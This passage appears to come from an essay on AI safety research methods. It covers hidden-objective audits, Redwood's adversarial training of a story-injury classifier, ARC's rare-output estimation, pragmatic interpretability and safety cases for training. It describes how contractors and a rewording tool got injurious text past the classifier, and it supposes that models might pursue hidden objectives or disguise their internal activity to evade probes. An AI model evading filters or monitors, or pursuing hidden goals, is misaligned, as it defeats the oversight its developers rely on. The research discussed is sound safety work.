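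Messy techniques count in the audit, because a team could win with any mixture of methods that worked. The audit tests people as well as tools. A breaker who only has to describe a plausible hidden objective never learns whether an investigator would have found it.

Three successes out of three are weak evidence about how often such audits work. If each team had only an even chance, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The training data also contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. If a model developed an objective on its own, investigators might search its training data and find nothing as revealing. They would also have to decide when to stop looking, whereas these teams knew there was something to find.

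### Training a filter to survive attack

Redwood's best-known attempt to join worst-case standards to engineering began with a suggestion from Christiano. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a harmless task and treated one kind of mistake as a catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and the team wanted a second model, the classifier, to block every continuation in which somebody got hurt.

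It trained a first version on about 166,000 labeled examples and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. Another language model rephrased these examples, and the team kept versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

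After each round the team trained a new classifier with the successful attacks included. The average time to find another failure roughly doubled:

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractor with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The team also tested the classifiers on about 100,000 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 described an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these. The test was too small to show much improvement, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

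Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the reliability to a simpler measure, which was setting the classifier to block anything it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This rejected about a quarter of harmless examples, but people liked the stories that got through as much as unfiltered ones. An analyst working on paper would have had trouble predicting that such a strict filter would reduce quality so little. It might reduce quality much more on a task with fewer acceptable answers.

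Later in 2022 the team said that its first public account had been too positive. That account described the tool as about 1,000 times more efficient, but the comparison was with random sampling. Compared with contractors working without the tool, the advantage was less than a factor of two. More seriously, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character dies gruesomely but to which the final classifier assigned almost no probability of injury.

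The team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because it could have run the project better. It had asked contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote about borderline injuries and gave the classifier few blatant examples. It had also updated the classifier only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' style.

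The researchers measured how long an attack took, so they could count a partial improvement as progress, which ARC's game doesn't allow. They still fell short of their goal, because a filter that an attacker can beat in 44 minutes is little use if one failure is a catastrophe. They then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, because they expected to learn faster. Christiano gave the same reason for working on toy cases, so people who run experiments are also drawn to clean problems.

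### How likely is the failure?

Redwood's test had too few failures to show whether training had made them rarer. Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on this problem at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how likely a model is to produce a certain output when its inputs come from a known distribution. Such an estimate is useful even to someone who already accepts that a failure is possible, since rare failures add up over many uses.

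"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling had less than a 1% chance of producing a one-in-10-million output even once.

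One approach, importance sampling, is to choose inputs that make the rare output more likely and then correct for that choice. If *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of input *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the search, each occurrence of the rare output counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Suppose only one input causes that output, and it normally comes up once in a million times. If the search tries it once in 100 times, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The average is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, which matches the normal probability.

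Another approach estimates the probability of a failure without needing to find one. It splits the model's last internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the rare output.

Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure, which is already the breaker's job. Wu and Hilton gave an example where this search would fail: a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but anyone can estimate the string's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. In the same way, a good estimator might warn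 developers about a failure without an example of it, and they could then train the model to lower the estimate.

To compare methods, Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* as follows, with lower scores being better:

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety work, because a developer who underestimates a danger may ignore it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules for this purpose. It reports that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates zero, while the method that combines internal states tends to overestimate. Its own approach multiplies the probabilities of a series of more likely steps. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each make a one-in-a-billion event.

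Estimates like these measure exactly how much a partial solution helps, since a change that makes a failure 100 times rarer lowers the estimate by a factor of 100. But someone has to choose the distribution of inputs, and a breaker can object that an attacker would choose different inputs. Wu and Hilton suggested a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. Their tests covered only single words or fragments, while the dangerous behavior people worry about usually takes many steps.

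ARC then moved back toward theory. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* described a new, more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling. ARC's conjecture, as *Low probability estimation* summarizes it, is that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. The team switched from language models to simpler networks, including untrained ones with random weights.

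ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an estimation method that succeeded on random networks without running them on any inputs. It passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer on real hardware. For rare events, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic.

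The method depends on the weights being random, and ARC says it must handle trained networks to be of practical use. That is still a long way off. ARC says that doing as well as sampling on a 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, would be a major breakthrough.

ARC's new goal therefore reduces the bias against partial solutions but not the pull toward analyzable cases. It also makes ARC less tempted to finish with an impossibility result, because ARC can now show progress by measuring whether a method beats sampling, without settling whether a complete solution exists. The random networks may still be the right place to start, because every network has random weights before training. ARC compares these networks to the base case of a proof by induction.

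### Choosing the simplest method that works

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, and many had hoped eventually to break whole models into parts they could explain. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into many simpler features that people can often name. In March 2025 the team reported that these features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and it made the tool a lower priority.

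In December the team set out what it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. It said researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety, find a task that lets them measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. If asking the model a clever question works as well as reading its internals, they should ask the question. Nanda also worked on the experiments with models that keep secrets, where the most effective methods were of this kind.

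This reduces the bias toward analyzable schemes more directly than anything ARC did, because a method isn't judged on its elegance. Any measurable gain over a simpler method counts as a result, so partial solutions qualify too. The team gave up on a complete explanation without trying to prove that one is impossible.

A preference for problems with a good measure of progress remains. A simple probe may be the best detector of harmful requests today because the model does nothing to evade it. If a later model learned to disguise its internal activity, developers might need the deeper understanding that now seems not worth the effort. ARC's work on random networks is partly a bet that they will need it.

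### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. Developers would have to make these cases while still building the model, whereas the debate sketch covers a finished system. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason for the earlier timing, since a check made only before a product's release would have come too late.

A requirement like this would make room for both kinds of work. Breakers could list the ways the next stage of training might go wrong, and the developer would have to answer each one with an argument, an experiment or a safeguard. Messy techniques could be accepted if somebody had measured them, and so could a partial solution if the developer explained what would catch the remaining failures.

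But the final decision is still yes or no, so someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable. If any plausible failure story were enough to stop training, the rule would amount to ARC's worst-case criterion, which probably no developer could meet. A rule that only required passing a fixed set of tests would miss whatever the tests didn't cover. A safety case for training also has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. The best evidence will usually come from the previous version, and a breaker can reasonably ask what the new model might learn that the old one hadn't.

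Developers would also have a commercial reason to fill a safety case with the tests their models pass. Reviewers could counter this by requiring developers to list the failures they have no test for and explain why they are continuing despite them.

### Failures nobody can test yet

In the discussion of Wentworth's critique, someone described two imaginary researchers. Alice spends months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces small but tangible results and feels he is making progress. The commenter who called for more experiments objected that nobody had shown ELK to be hopeless, so Alice may have given up too soon. But the example also shows how a field can end up with many researchers like Bob. Experiments produce papers, and papers attract funding and students, whether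 or not the experiments address the most dangerous failures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI project carries a 10% risk of disaster. Six points come from failures researchers can reproduce in a laboratory, and four from failures they can't. Good engineering might cut the six points to one, which would halve the total risk. After that, even perfect work on the testable failures could remove only one more point. Halving the other risk would remove two points, but the team that did it would have no measurements to demonstrate the reduction.

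Demski doubts that present tests provide much evidence about far more capable systems. That doubt applies here too, because researchers may be able to test only a mild form of a failure. Encouragingly, Mallen and colleagues found that their probes closed more of the gap in more capable models. A breaker who expects human simulators in very capable models can accept this finding but predict that the trend will reverse. Researchers can check that prediction by repeating the experiment on each new generation of models, but only for questions they can answer themselves.

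Breakers can also attack the experiments by asking what else could have produced a result. A result can be repeatable and still not measure what the researchers think it does, as Redwood's team suspected when its classifier seemed to get better at spotting attacks. In the experiments on the models with Alice and Bob, the probe might be reporting what a well-informed person would believe rather than the truth. To test for that, researchers would need questions that well-informed people get wrong and whose true answers come out later. They could train a model on records that contain the evidence for a correction, then build the probe using only what experts believed before the correction.
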